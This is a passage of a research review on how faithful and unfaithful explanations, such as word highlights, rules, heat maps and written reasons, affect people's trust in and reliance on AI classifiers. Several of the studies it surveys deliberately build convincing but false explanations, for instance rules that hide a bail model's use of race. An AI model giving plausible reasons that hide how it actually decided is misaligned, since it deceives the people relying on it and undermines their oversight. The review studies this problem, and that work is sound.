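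The first two rows involve no model, so Chan and colleagues counted the sentence's true label as the right answer. In the other rows, the right answer was the model's prediction. The 92% therefore measures how often people could tell whether an ordinary sentence about a film was positive or negative, not how well they understood a model without highlights. Human highlights lowered this figure to 81%, which is odd because the right answers were the same. Perhaps the annotators took some highlights as a hint that the model had made a mistake.

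Chan and colleagues trained A2R+P on human rationales, and its highlights matched them well by the usual overlap scores. But it often predicted the wrong label. People who saw its highlights guessed its prediction correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, yet they were more confident than with any other model's highlights. Chan and colleagues give it as an example of how overlap scores can mislead.

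However, the highlights may not have caused all of those wrong guesses. Someone who ignored them and assumed that the model had picked the sentence's true sentiment would also guess wrong whenever the model was wrong. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a group that guessed A2R+P's labels without highlights. The annotators also agreed only weakly, with kappas of 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for fit. With five people and 50 sentences, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

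### Helpful highlights and wrong answers

In most of these studies, people judged a label or a highlight but did not have to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people make that decision. Each participant read eight questions, each with short source texts and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The title in the text is "Khagan", but the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlight marked nearby words such as "posthumously declared".

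Each participant saw only one type of explanation, with at least 15 people per type. Some saw highlights from integrated gradients or from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, both applied to the language model BERT. Others saw highlights that people had made in an earlier part of the study to explain their own answers. One comparison group saw only the answer marked in the text, and another saw no highlights. The remaining groups saw written explanations or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. To make the machine highlights look more human, they showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had marked.

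Participants rated human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, and 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also rated human highlights higher in quality than integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. However, marking only the answer was not significantly worse than showing human highlights, which weakens the case for human-like highlights. For this task, people may mainly have wanted to know where to look.

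Pafla and colleagues propose that people rate a highlight by checking whether it marks the words they would have marked, and call this *explanation confirmation bias*. They noticed it in themselves while preparing the study, when machine highlights that matched their own choices pleased them and the rest frustrated them. If they are right, participants were rewarding what this report calls alignment with intuition. Participants who believed the human highlights came from the AI still found them more helpful, even though those highlights recorded other people's reasons and could have been faithful to BERT only by accident.

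Participants' trust did not differ significantly between the types of highlight, and neither did how often they judged the answers correctly. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect the modest effects typical of this field, so the types may still differ. Among the groups given written explanations, people trusted sentences copied or paraphrased from the source text more than explanations by ChatGPT, but their performance did not differ significantly.

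Participants who trusted the AI more tended to judge its answers less accurately (r = −0.38, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), and the paper's title refers to this result. Participants also tended to perform worse if they were more satisfied with the explanations (r = −0.25) or found them more helpful (r = −0.26). They accepted 95% of the correct answers but also 48% of the wrong ones, so most of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

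Pafla and colleagues read this as a sign that trust and seemingly helpful explanations can lead to over-reliance. But poor performance could instead have led to the trust. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after all eight questions and never learned which answers were wrong, so those who overlooked the errors would have thought the AI was right nearly every time and reported more trust. The size of the correlation also depends on the 50% error rate. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, people inclined to accept its answers would have scored well.

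### Trust ratings in student theses

A few student projects have directly studied trust in highlighted words. *Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025) compared rationales chosen by people with rationales chosen by a language model. Its 211 participants saw tweets about disasters, each with a category label and words extracted from the tweet as the reason for that label. Neither trust nor distrust differed significantly between the two sources. Participants thought the rationales fit the labels fairly well and were moderately useful.

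*The Role of Prior AI Experience in Evaluating Human vs. LLM-Generated Rationales* (Chen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on the same kind of task, reports a similar result with 114 participants. On a seven-point reliability scale that included a question about trust, human rationales averaged 4.6 and those of the language model Llama 3.2 averaged 4.7. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be as large as about half a point. At the end of the survey, participants were told that the rationales came from either people or a language model, and 61% guessed the wrong source.

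The design of Chen's study made a difference in trust hard to detect. Each participant saw only five tweets, and the students who prepared them kept only tweets for which the human and the model had chosen the same label. The tweets were short, so the two sets of marked words often overlapped, although the model tended to mark whole sentences and the students tended to mark key words. The students also agreed poorly with each other about what to mark, and some participants complained that the survey was hard to follow. More importantly, both theses varied who had chosen the words, but nobody tested whether Llama's choices were faithful, so similar trust in the two sources is little evidence of how readers would respond to an unfaithful highlight.

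For the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people evaluate 100 hate speech classifications in four forms. One form gave only the label from a BERT classifier. The other three added an explanation written by a GPT model, which worked alone in one form, was given BERT's label in another, and was given both the label and SHAP scores for the words in the third. The participants rated each item from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, for a total of 9,600 ratings.

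Participants in Aziz's thesis rated all three kinds of GPT explanation higher than the label alone on every scale. But their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (r below 0.03). Aziz concludes that people could not distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

The result shows only that participants' ratings did not track agreement with HateXplain's annotators, not that participants were blind to unfaithfulness. Aziz defined faithfulness by agreement with HateXplain's human rationales, which does not show what a model used. The crowd workers who marked those rationales knew nothing about BERT or GPT, so a participant who understood the classifier perfectly could have given ratings that did not correlate with the measure.

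Aziz also reports that trust hardly fell when the classification was wrong, staying at 96 to 98% of its level for correct classifications. Some of HateXplain's labels are doubtful, so participants may have had good reason to accept some of the supposed errors, and their trust was not necessarily misplaced. All the ratings also came from only eight people. This thesis and the disaster-tweet theses deserve little weight as evidence about trust.

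### Why ratings cannot settle the question

Readers cannot see what the model computed, so their ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, even when the scale is labelled "faithfulness". Ratings are useful for measuring plausibility, and they don't assume that a good highlight must match one annotator's marks. But word length and the form of the passage also affect ratings, and each study asks people a different question. The highlight that best supports a label may not be the most helpful one for deciding whether the label is correct.

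Liking an explanation is also different from relying on the model. A reader may like a highlight because it leads her to the sentence that proves the answer wrong. Another may find the highlight useless but accept the answer because it sounds right.

In Pafla and colleagues' study, highlights from integrated gradients had the lowest scores for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, and people took longer with them than with human highlights. Yet participants who saw them judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 72% for those who saw human highlights and 79% for those who saw none. These differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made people examine the answers more carefully. The percentages combine judgments of correct and incorrect answers, so we cannot tell from them whether the better-liked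 highlights led people to accept more errors.

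## Experiments that vary how faithful the explanation is

Pafla and colleagues compared highlights from different sources but did not control how faithful they were. A more direct test gives some readers faithful highlights and others unfaithful ones, for the same texts and predictions.

Readers cannot tell by looking whether a highlight is faithful, so faithfulness can affect them only through some other difference that they can see. Unfaithful highlights might look less sensible, or they might correlate differently with the model's errors over many texts, or the experimenter might tell readers how faithful the highlights are. If faithful explanations increase readers' trust in an experiment, researchers still need to determine which visible difference caused the increase.

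### Random highlights on offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared faithful highlights with random ones. Participants imagined managing the social media pages of a company that targets people aged 15 to 20, and were asked to identify offensive tweets. They first labelled 15 tweets without help, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets while seeing a classifier's label for each one. The second set was in fact the same as the first, so a changed answer could reveal the classifier's influence. Finally, they filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire and rated how well they understood the system. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses.

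The researchers used three classifiers. The first was a neural network with 97% accuracy. The second added up a weight for each word, and the researchers made it cruder by setting every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to −1, which left it with 76% accuracy. The third was the same kind of network as the first but was trained on reversed labels, so its accuracy was 3%.

Each classifier came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none, which made nine groups of about 32 people. The highlights always marked four words per tweet, and tweets averaged 14 to 15 words. For the neural networks, the researchers chose the faithful words with L2X, a method that trains a selector to find the words most informative about a model's output. For the 76% classifier, they used its word weights.

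They also checked that the faithful highlights were in fact faithful. They cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again, a sufficiency test that counts matching labels instead of measuring confidence. The most accurate classifier gave the same label as it did for the full tweet 98% of the time with the faithful words and 74% of the time with random words. With only one word, the figures were 97% and 58%.

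The random words reproduced the label 74% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Half the tweets were inoffensive, and four random words from an inoffensive tweet probably still look inoffensive to the classifier. Four random words from an offensive tweet will sometimes include the insult. The random highlights were therefore less faithful on average, but some were still faithful. Each participant saw one of ten sets of tweets, and in one set the random words reproduced the label 93% of the time.

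The last column of the table covers cases where a participant first labelled a tweet correctly but the classifier labelled it incorrectly. It gives the share of these cases in which the participant switched to the wrong label.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Perceived understanding (1–5) | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
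| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.09 |

Accuracy affected trust more than highlights did, and neither kind of highlight raised trust. For the classifier with 76% accuracy, random highlights cut trust from 2.6 to 2.2, a large drop given a standard deviation of about 0.5, while faithful highlights left it unchanged. For the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered trust from 3.0 to 2.7. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that readers expect humanlike reasons and are put off by highlights that reflect statistical patterns, even when those highlights are faithful. The 76% classifier also made three or four mistakes in every 15 tweets, so readers who saw its random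 highlights saw wrong predictions as well.

No kind of highlight made people trust the 3% classifier, and Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But anyone who reads the tweets can see that this classifier is bad. Faults are much harder to notice in a classifier that uses a shortcut but is usually right, like the one that relies on "DVD".

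The switching rates for the 97% classifier are surprising because faithful highlights seem to have misled people most. However, this classifier made only one mistake per set of tweets, so each participant could be misled at most once. With about 32 people in a group, a rate of 0.36 is at most 11 or 12 people, 0.17 is five or six, and 0.06 is two. Papenmeier and colleagues report a significant difference between faithful highlights and no highlights, but they also call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable. The three rates were almost equal for the 76% classifier, which gave each participant more chances to be misled.

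The effect at 97% could be real if people are less careful with a classifier that is nearly always right. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. They suggest that participants were similarly inattentive when they followed the highlighted labels, but reported less trust when they stopped to think about it. The effect could also be due to chance. Carton, Mei and Resnick's *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* used similar material and found that explanations of this type had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how often they agreed with an unreliable model.

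Random highlights on the 76% classifier's labels did change behaviour in other ways. When participants had first made the same mistake as the classifier, they corrected it in 19% of cases with random highlights, 9% with faithful ones and 5% with none. But when they had been wrong and the classifier was right, they adopted its label in only 19% of cases with random highlights, compared with 27% with faithful ones and 33% with none. This looks more like general distrust of the classifier than an improved ability to spot its errors.

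The trust scores also allow a rough test of whether trust is warranted, meaning that it falls when the model gets worse. Trust was lower for the 76% classifier than for the 97% one by 0.4 without highlights, 0.5 with random highlights, and only 0.1 with faithful highlights. Faithful highlights may therefore have made trust less responsive to the model's real ability. But the groups are too small to be confident of this, and the faithful highlights for the two classifiers came from different methods, so those for the weaker classifier may have looked better.

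A larger problem is that random highlights are implausible as well as unfaithful. They often mark words like "the" or "to", whereas a faithful highlight on an offensive tweet often marks the insult, which readers would choose too. For the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered perceived understanding from 3.7 to 2.9, so readers evidently noticed something wrong. They could not see what the classifier had computed, so their distrust was more likely caused by how odd the highlights looked than by their unfaithfulness. The experiment did not test convincing but unfaithful highlights, which Papenmeier and colleagues leave as a question for future research.

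### Convincing reasons with no model behind them

One way to produce a convincing but unfaithful explanation is to invent both the prediction and the reason. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) did this with Eurovision songs in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. Each of 80 participants read the lyrics of ten songs, heard 20 seconds of each, and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They then saw predictions attributed to an AI and could change their answers. The researchers had invented these predictions and made exactly half of them wrong.

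Half of the participants also saw a written explanation for each prediction. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had most influenced the prediction, and asked it to write the explanation. The explanation for one Austrian song included praise for the line's "sense of determination and perseverance" and a prediction that the song would win.

These reasons did not make people follow the AI more often. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in only 8% of cases, with or without reasons. Ten people switched at least once without reasons, and seven switched at least once with them. Median trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −0.22 with reasons and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire and the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw the reasons were also more pessimistic about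 the AI's chances of picking the next Eurovision winner.

The explanations sounded convincing to many participants. Of the 23 who commented on them, two called them implausible, and five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Nobody pointed out this contradiction. With so little switching in either group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on reliance.

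Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, did find an effect, using tasks that people can hardly judge for themselves. The 162 participants used tables of data to predict, for example, whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They made a prediction, saw that of a system called SAL3, and then kept or changed their own. SAL3 picked its answers at random, and the researchers selected cases in which half of these answers were wrong.

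One group also saw an explanation for each answer. For instance, one explanation was that SAL3 predicted a low risk of stroke because 86% of people with similar values were at low risk. A program had searched the records for similar cases and reported the percentage with the predicted outcome, but not the number of cases, which could be small. If the percentage was below 60%, the program instead listed values that would supposedly have led to the opposite prediction.

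People who saw explanations reported more trust and were more likely to switch to SAL3's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Their odds of switching were 2.18 times those of people who saw no explanations (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56), so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Among people with no confidence in their first answer, the estimated chance of switching was 87% with explanations and 71% without. Among the most confident, it was 14% with explanations and 10% without.

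The difference between the two studies fits the prediction that convincing explanations matter most when people find a task hard to judge. Eurovision participants could hear the music and often had firm opinions, while few people can tell from a table of chemical measurements whether water is safe. But Sadeghi and colleagues tested in their experiment whether explanations had more effect on less confident people, and found no significant difference. The studies also differ in the kind of explanation, the size of the groups and the way people reviewed their answers, so task difficulty is only one possible reason for the different results.

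Some participants may also have had a reason to be persuaded, since the statistics in the SAL3 explanations were true and a reader could reasonably treat them as evidence about the case. Four of the six predictions with such statistics were correct, compared with two of the six with the other kind of explanation. The analysis of switching combined correct and incorrect predictions, so it measures how often people followed the system but does not isolate over-reliance.

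Neither study had a group that saw faithful explanations. A faithful explanation of SAL3 would have been that it chose its answer at random, and few people would have kept trusting it after reading that. The experiment therefore shows that a convincing but unfaithful explanation can make people trust a system they have no reason to trust, but not how such an explanation compares with a faithful explanation of a system that uses the data.

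### Hiding the real reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, compared a model's real reasons with convincing substitutes. They studied bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant may go free before trial. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

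Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. It was right 83% of the time. They also generated three other sets of rules to explain the model. These matched its predictions for 97 to 99% of defendants, although two of them left out race and gender.

The paper calls this agreement "fidelity", but it is a weaker property than faithfulness, because it compares only predictions and not the reasons for them. A proof in the paper shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose two facts, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model's output is 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the explanation gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0. Then

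fidelity = 1 − (share of cases where the explanation and the model disagree) = 1 − 0 = 1

The explanation has perfect fidelity even though it names a fact that the model never uses. Real data rarely contain perfect duplicates, but other facts, such as a postcode, can often partly stand in for race.

Then 41 of the 47 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

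| Rules shown | Race and gender included? | Jail and court history included? | Same prediction as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% is one person, and the difference between 70% and 88% means little. But the difference between the rules that mentioned race and gender and those that hid them is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The students gave the same reason in their written comments. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did not protect them. Letting people ask questions may be a better safeguard. Of six other students who could ask to see how the model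 treated defendants of different races or genders, only one trusted it.

This is strong evidence that an unfaithful explanation can make people trust a model they would rightly distrust if given a faithful one. The finding does not transfer directly to explanations that highlight words, because the students judged rules for a whole model, not the reason for one prediction, and they objected to race because using it is unfair, whether or not it looks predictive. They also only said what they would do, without deciding whether to follow the model in a particular case.

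### Deliberately false explanations of headlines

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, studied false explanations in a writing task. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who received headline suggestions from AI assistants. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the suggestions in 11 styles. In some styles the model explained its reasoning before or after the headline, and in others the researchers told it to give a false explanation. In one style the model gave no real explanation and only claimed that it had thought carefully.

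Participants first rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5, for whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. Ratings did not differ significantly between styles on any question, and most people agreed that they trusted the assistant. Participants then compared groups of responses side by side and ranked them by trustworthiness. They ranked deliberately false explanations below ordinary ones but above responses that only claimed careful thought.

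Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may notice misleading explanations when they can compare them, but are poor at catching them when they see only one. Rating explanations one at a time is closer to everyday use, since people usually see a single response. But those ratings clustered near 4, which leaves little room for differences to appear, while ranking forces people to state a preference.

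The ranking could also reflect a difference in plausibility, as in the experiment with random highlights. Nobody measured whether the false explanations were as plausible as the others, and a model told to give a false reason may produce a worse one. In one style, the false explanation referred to randomly chosen articles, which could have looked irrelevant. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary explanations were faithful, which nobody tested.

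The study could not measure over-reliance because there is no single correct headline. *When AI Persuades* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. It reports that when people based their trust on the explanation, their trust was about the same for persuasive explanations of wrong answers as for harmless explanations.

### Crossing faithfulness with alignment

To separate the two properties, an experimenter needs all four combinations of them. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested all four, with images instead of text. The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They saw heat maps that supposedly marked the areas a model had relied on, and each map was either aligned with expert knowledge or not. To make faithfulness visible, the researchers showed a score with every map and explained what it meant:

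F-score = (altered copies of the image on which the explanation and the model give the same or nearly the same output) / (all altered copies)

The idea is similar to LIME, in which a simple formula approximates the model on slightly changed inputs. A score near 1 means the formula approximates the model well, and a score near 0 means the map gives almost no information about the model. The researchers used no real models. They drew the maps by hand, gave them scores such as 0.95 or 0.05, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

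The study used three tasks so that each group could be expert in one and inexpert in another. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught neither group to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, which doctors already know how to do. After each map, participants recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2.

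The table shows how much higher the average trust score was with an aligned map than with an unaligned one, and with a high F-score than with a low one. An asterisk marks results reported in the paper as statistically significant.

| Comparison | Trained students, butterflies | Doctors, X-rays | Untrained doctors, butterflies | Students, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned vs unaligned, high F-score | 1.50* | 1.81* | −0.10 | 0.23 |
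| Aligned vs unaligned, low F-score | 1.05* | 1.11* | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| High vs low F-score, aligned map | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| High vs low F-score, unaligned map | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.80* | 0.09 |

The second row is the most relevant to convincing but unfaithful explanations. An F-score near 0 means the map is almost useless for understanding the model. People who knew the subject still trusted the model about one point more when the map marked the right part of the image, although the part it marked should not have mattered. One doctor wrote that the map's agreement with the diagnosis was "more important than any F value stats". Readers of ordinary highlights get no such score, so they have even less reason to discount a convincing highlight.

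Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four relevant differences was significant, and the students' differences on X-rays were small. Laypeople could not judge the maps, so they had only the score to rely on, as one student said. The doctors did not completely ignore the score either. On aligned X-ray maps, a high F-score raised their trust by 0.82 (p = 0.0026), which narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

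The paper misprints that threshold as 0.0001. To correct for running 36 tests, the researchers divided the usual 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014. They evidently used the correct figure, because the paper marks results with p-values as high as 0.00077 as significant. The experts' p-values in the second row of the table are between 0.0002 and 0.0003, so they pass the correct threshold but would fail the printed one. The appendix also gives the same two test statistics, 5.78 and 4.5, for experts in two different tasks, although their average differences were not the same. At least one pair is probably a copying error.

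Each task had only four images, one for each combination of alignment and faithfulness. An unusually clear X-ray or well-drawn map would therefore look like an effect of either factor. This is less likely to explain the result because it recurred across three tasks. Participants decided only whether to recommend a model, so the experiment measured trust and not reliance.

### Which combinations have been tested

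The table groups the experiments by the explanations they compared. "Plausible" covers explanations that looked reasonable and explanations that matched what people knew or wanted.

| Study | Material | Explanations compared | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Tweets | Faithful and probably plausible; unfaithful and implausible; none | Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier; both kinds lowered it in the 97% classifier | More switches to wrong labels with faithful highlights at 97%, from very few cases; no clear difference at 76% |
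| Spillner and colleagues | Song lyrics and audio | Unfaithful and plausible; none | Slightly higher with reasons, not significant | None found |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Tables of data | Unfaithful and plausible; none | Higher with explanations | More switching to the system's answer |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Rules for bail decisions | Faithful and implausible; unfaithful and plausible | 9.1% trusted the model when they saw its real rules, 88% with the most appealing substitute | Not measured |
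| Sharma and colleagues | Headlines | Ordinary explanations of unknown faithfulness; deliberately false ones | False ones lower in direct comparison only | Not measured |
| Han and colleagues | Images | All four, with a faithfulness score shown | Alignment raised experts' trust, even with a low score | Not measured |

Only one of these six studies tested all four combinations, and it did not use text or record decisions about individual predictions. Convincing but unfaithful explanations clearly raised trust in three studies, which used bail rules, images and tables of data. The evidence that such explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers is much weaker and comes mainly from Sadeghi and colleagues, who counted switches to right and wrong answers together.

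We cannot fill the gap by assuming that people rely more on an AI they trust more. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people use an AI's suggestions to predict which university students would drop out. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI. Explanations raised trust only when people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but answering first also increased over-reliance in this task. Participants answered first in all three experiments in the table that measured reliance, so those results may not apply to programs that show the prediction immediately.

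Another difficulty is that people may not read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a related study on the same dropout task, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. The researchers later decided that they had hidden it too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the AI. Still, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases, and they took about 46% less time when the suggestion agreed with their own answer. An experiment could therefore find no effect of faithfulness because participants skimmed the highlights. It is most likely to find an effect where the model contradicts the reader.

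A better test on text would need two comparisons. The first could use reviews that contain more than one sensible reason for the verdict. If a review calls a film "dull", "wasted", "tedious" and "flat", and the classifier relies on the first two words, a faithful highlight would mark "dull" and "wasted", while an unfaithful one would mark "tedious" and "flat". Independent readers could confirm that both highlights look equally convincing. Trust should then be the same for both, and a difference would mean that the highlights differed in some way the experimenter had overlooked.

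The second comparison would use a classifier that relies on a shortcut, the word "DVD". One group would see that word highlighted, and the other would see the more plausible "dull" and "wasted", including in reviews that the classifier gets wrong. Because the explanations would differ in both faithfulness and plausibility, the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. But developers face this choice between explanations in practice, and the experiment would measure how it affects the number of errors people accept.

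It would also need many more wrong predictions than Papenmeier and colleagues had for their 97% classifier. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong answers that two groups accept, a standard estimate of the number of independent decisions each group needs is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to make about 350 decisions about wrong answers. More would be needed if each person makes several, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. In the tweet experiment, the groups with the 97% classifier each made at most about 32 decisions about wrong answers.

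## Highlights that contradict the reader's own judgement

A reader can disagree with a classifier about the answer, the words that matter, or both. In the DVD review, she accepts the answer but not the highlighted words as the reason for it. With a sarcastic review, she might agree that "brilliant" is the key word but disagree that the review is positive. Experimenters have to separate these disagreements, because people who reject a prediction with an odd highlight may be objecting only to the answer.

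### What an explanation can reveal

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that a reader must rely on her own *intuition* about the task to recognise when a model's answer is wrong. Attribution methods derive their highlights entirely from the model, so a highlight can teach her how the model decides but adds no information about how the task should be decided.

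The paper gives the example of an alien who sorts news stories by topic but cannot read any human language. If "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with sport and use the link to guess the model's answers for other stories. But the alien cannot tell whether the link makes sense, so its best policy is to accept every prediction.

In the formal argument, X is the text, Y is the correct answer, g is the model and E is the explanation. Since E comes from g alone, it is independent of Y given X and g. Chen, Feng and colleagues also assume that the model's prediction already makes the best use of everything in the model. A person who has seen the prediction and has no relevant intuitions therefore cannot use the explanation to improve on it. On tasks where people do not already know the answers, a person and a model together can do better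 than either alone only if the person's intuitions contribute something.

Two kinds of intuition can help a reader judge a highlight. One is about *relevance*, or whether a word bears on the question, and a highlight on "DVD" conflicts with it. The other is about *mechanism*, or whether the word points towards the answer the model gave. A classifier that treated "dull" as praise would be using a relevant word in the wrong direction.

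### Separating the answer from the reason

Chen, Feng and colleagues then asked 242 participants to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using profiles that gave only age and education. Each profile came with a made-up prediction and a made-up highlight on the attribute that had supposedly mattered more. For 136 participants, the profiles were readable. The other 106 saw the attributes only as "feature A" and "feature B", which left them in much the same position as the alien.

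People agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time when they saw anonymous features and 54.32% of the time when they saw readable profiles. This supports the idea that people follow a model more when they have no basis for judging it. However, half of the predictions contradicted what someone who considers education more important would answer, so readers who trusted their own opinions would have agreed about half the time. The size of the gap therefore depends on the mix of predictions. The invented profiles also had no correct answers, so the experiment measured agreement rather than over-reliance.

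Before they started, participants with readable profiles said whether age or education mattered more to income and whether income rises with each. Seventy of them believed, as the researchers had assumed, that education matters more and that income rises with both. The two attributes conflicted in every profile, which described either a person aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or a person aged 46 to 49 who had only been to middle school. These 70 readers would probably expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less. The table shows how often they agreed with each kind of prediction, using the young graduate as the example.

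| Highlighted attribute | Prediction for the young graduate | Fits the highlighted attribute? | Fits the reader's likely answer? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Above $50,000 | Yes | Yes | 90.71% |
| Age | Below $50,000 | Yes | No | 25.00% |
| Education | Below $50,000 | No | No | 22.14% |
| Age | Above $50,000 | No | Yes | 83.57% |

The drop from 90.71% to 25.00% can't be attributed to highlighting the wrong attribute alone, because the prediction changed too, and participants who never looked at the highlights could have produced the same drop. As Chen, Feng and colleagues point out, only the comparison between 90.71% and 83.57% isolates the effect of the explanation, because the predictions in those two rows are identical. Each row covers 140 decisions, and participants agreed with the model ten fewer times when the highlight was odd (117 instead of 127). The difference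 is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small. When the prediction contradicted the reader's likely answer, the choice of highlight made a difference of only four decisions.

Even the loss of ten agreements may overstate the effect of highlighting an irrelevant word. The highlight in those cases marked the less important attribute and presented being 24 as the reason for a high income, although that age suggests a low one. This is stranger than highlighting "DVD" in a negative review.

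### Three routes to overriding a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions, to find out how people weigh a model's reasons against their own. Half predicted people's incomes from profiles. The other half read online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Most participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

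LIME highlighted the ten most influential words in each biography. Red words supported the model's answer, blue words counted against it, and darker shades meant more influence. As a different kind of explanation, participants also saw the two most similar biographies from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the person's real profession.

Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with highlights (or bar charts, for the income profiles) and eight with similar examples. The model was wrong in six of the 16 cases. The researchers included more errors than usual to see how people dealt with them.

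People overrode the model in three ways:

- They had a firm opinion about the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and decided to ignore the prediction for one.
- They objected to the model's reasons. In a biography of an "adjunct clinical lecturer", a participant noticed that the model had picked up "university" but not "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not really a professor.
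- They saw signs that the prediction was unreliable, such as evidence that was evenly balanced or a large weight on gender.

Readers can spot signs of unreliability without knowing the subject. For example, they could notice that the red and blue words were balanced, even if they couldn't suggest a better answer. But few participants noticed such signs in highlights. The signs were much easier to see in the similar examples, where the model had sometimes been wrong about both of them.

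The table gives the number of correct answers for the biographies.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before seeing highlights | 47 of 65 (72%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| With prediction and highlights | 58 of 65 (89%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Alone, before seeing similar examples | 41 of 65 (63%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| With prediction and similar examples | 55 of 65 (85%) | 19 of 39 (49%) |

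With highlights, people moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than the 60% people achieved alone. With similar examples, accuracy was 71%.

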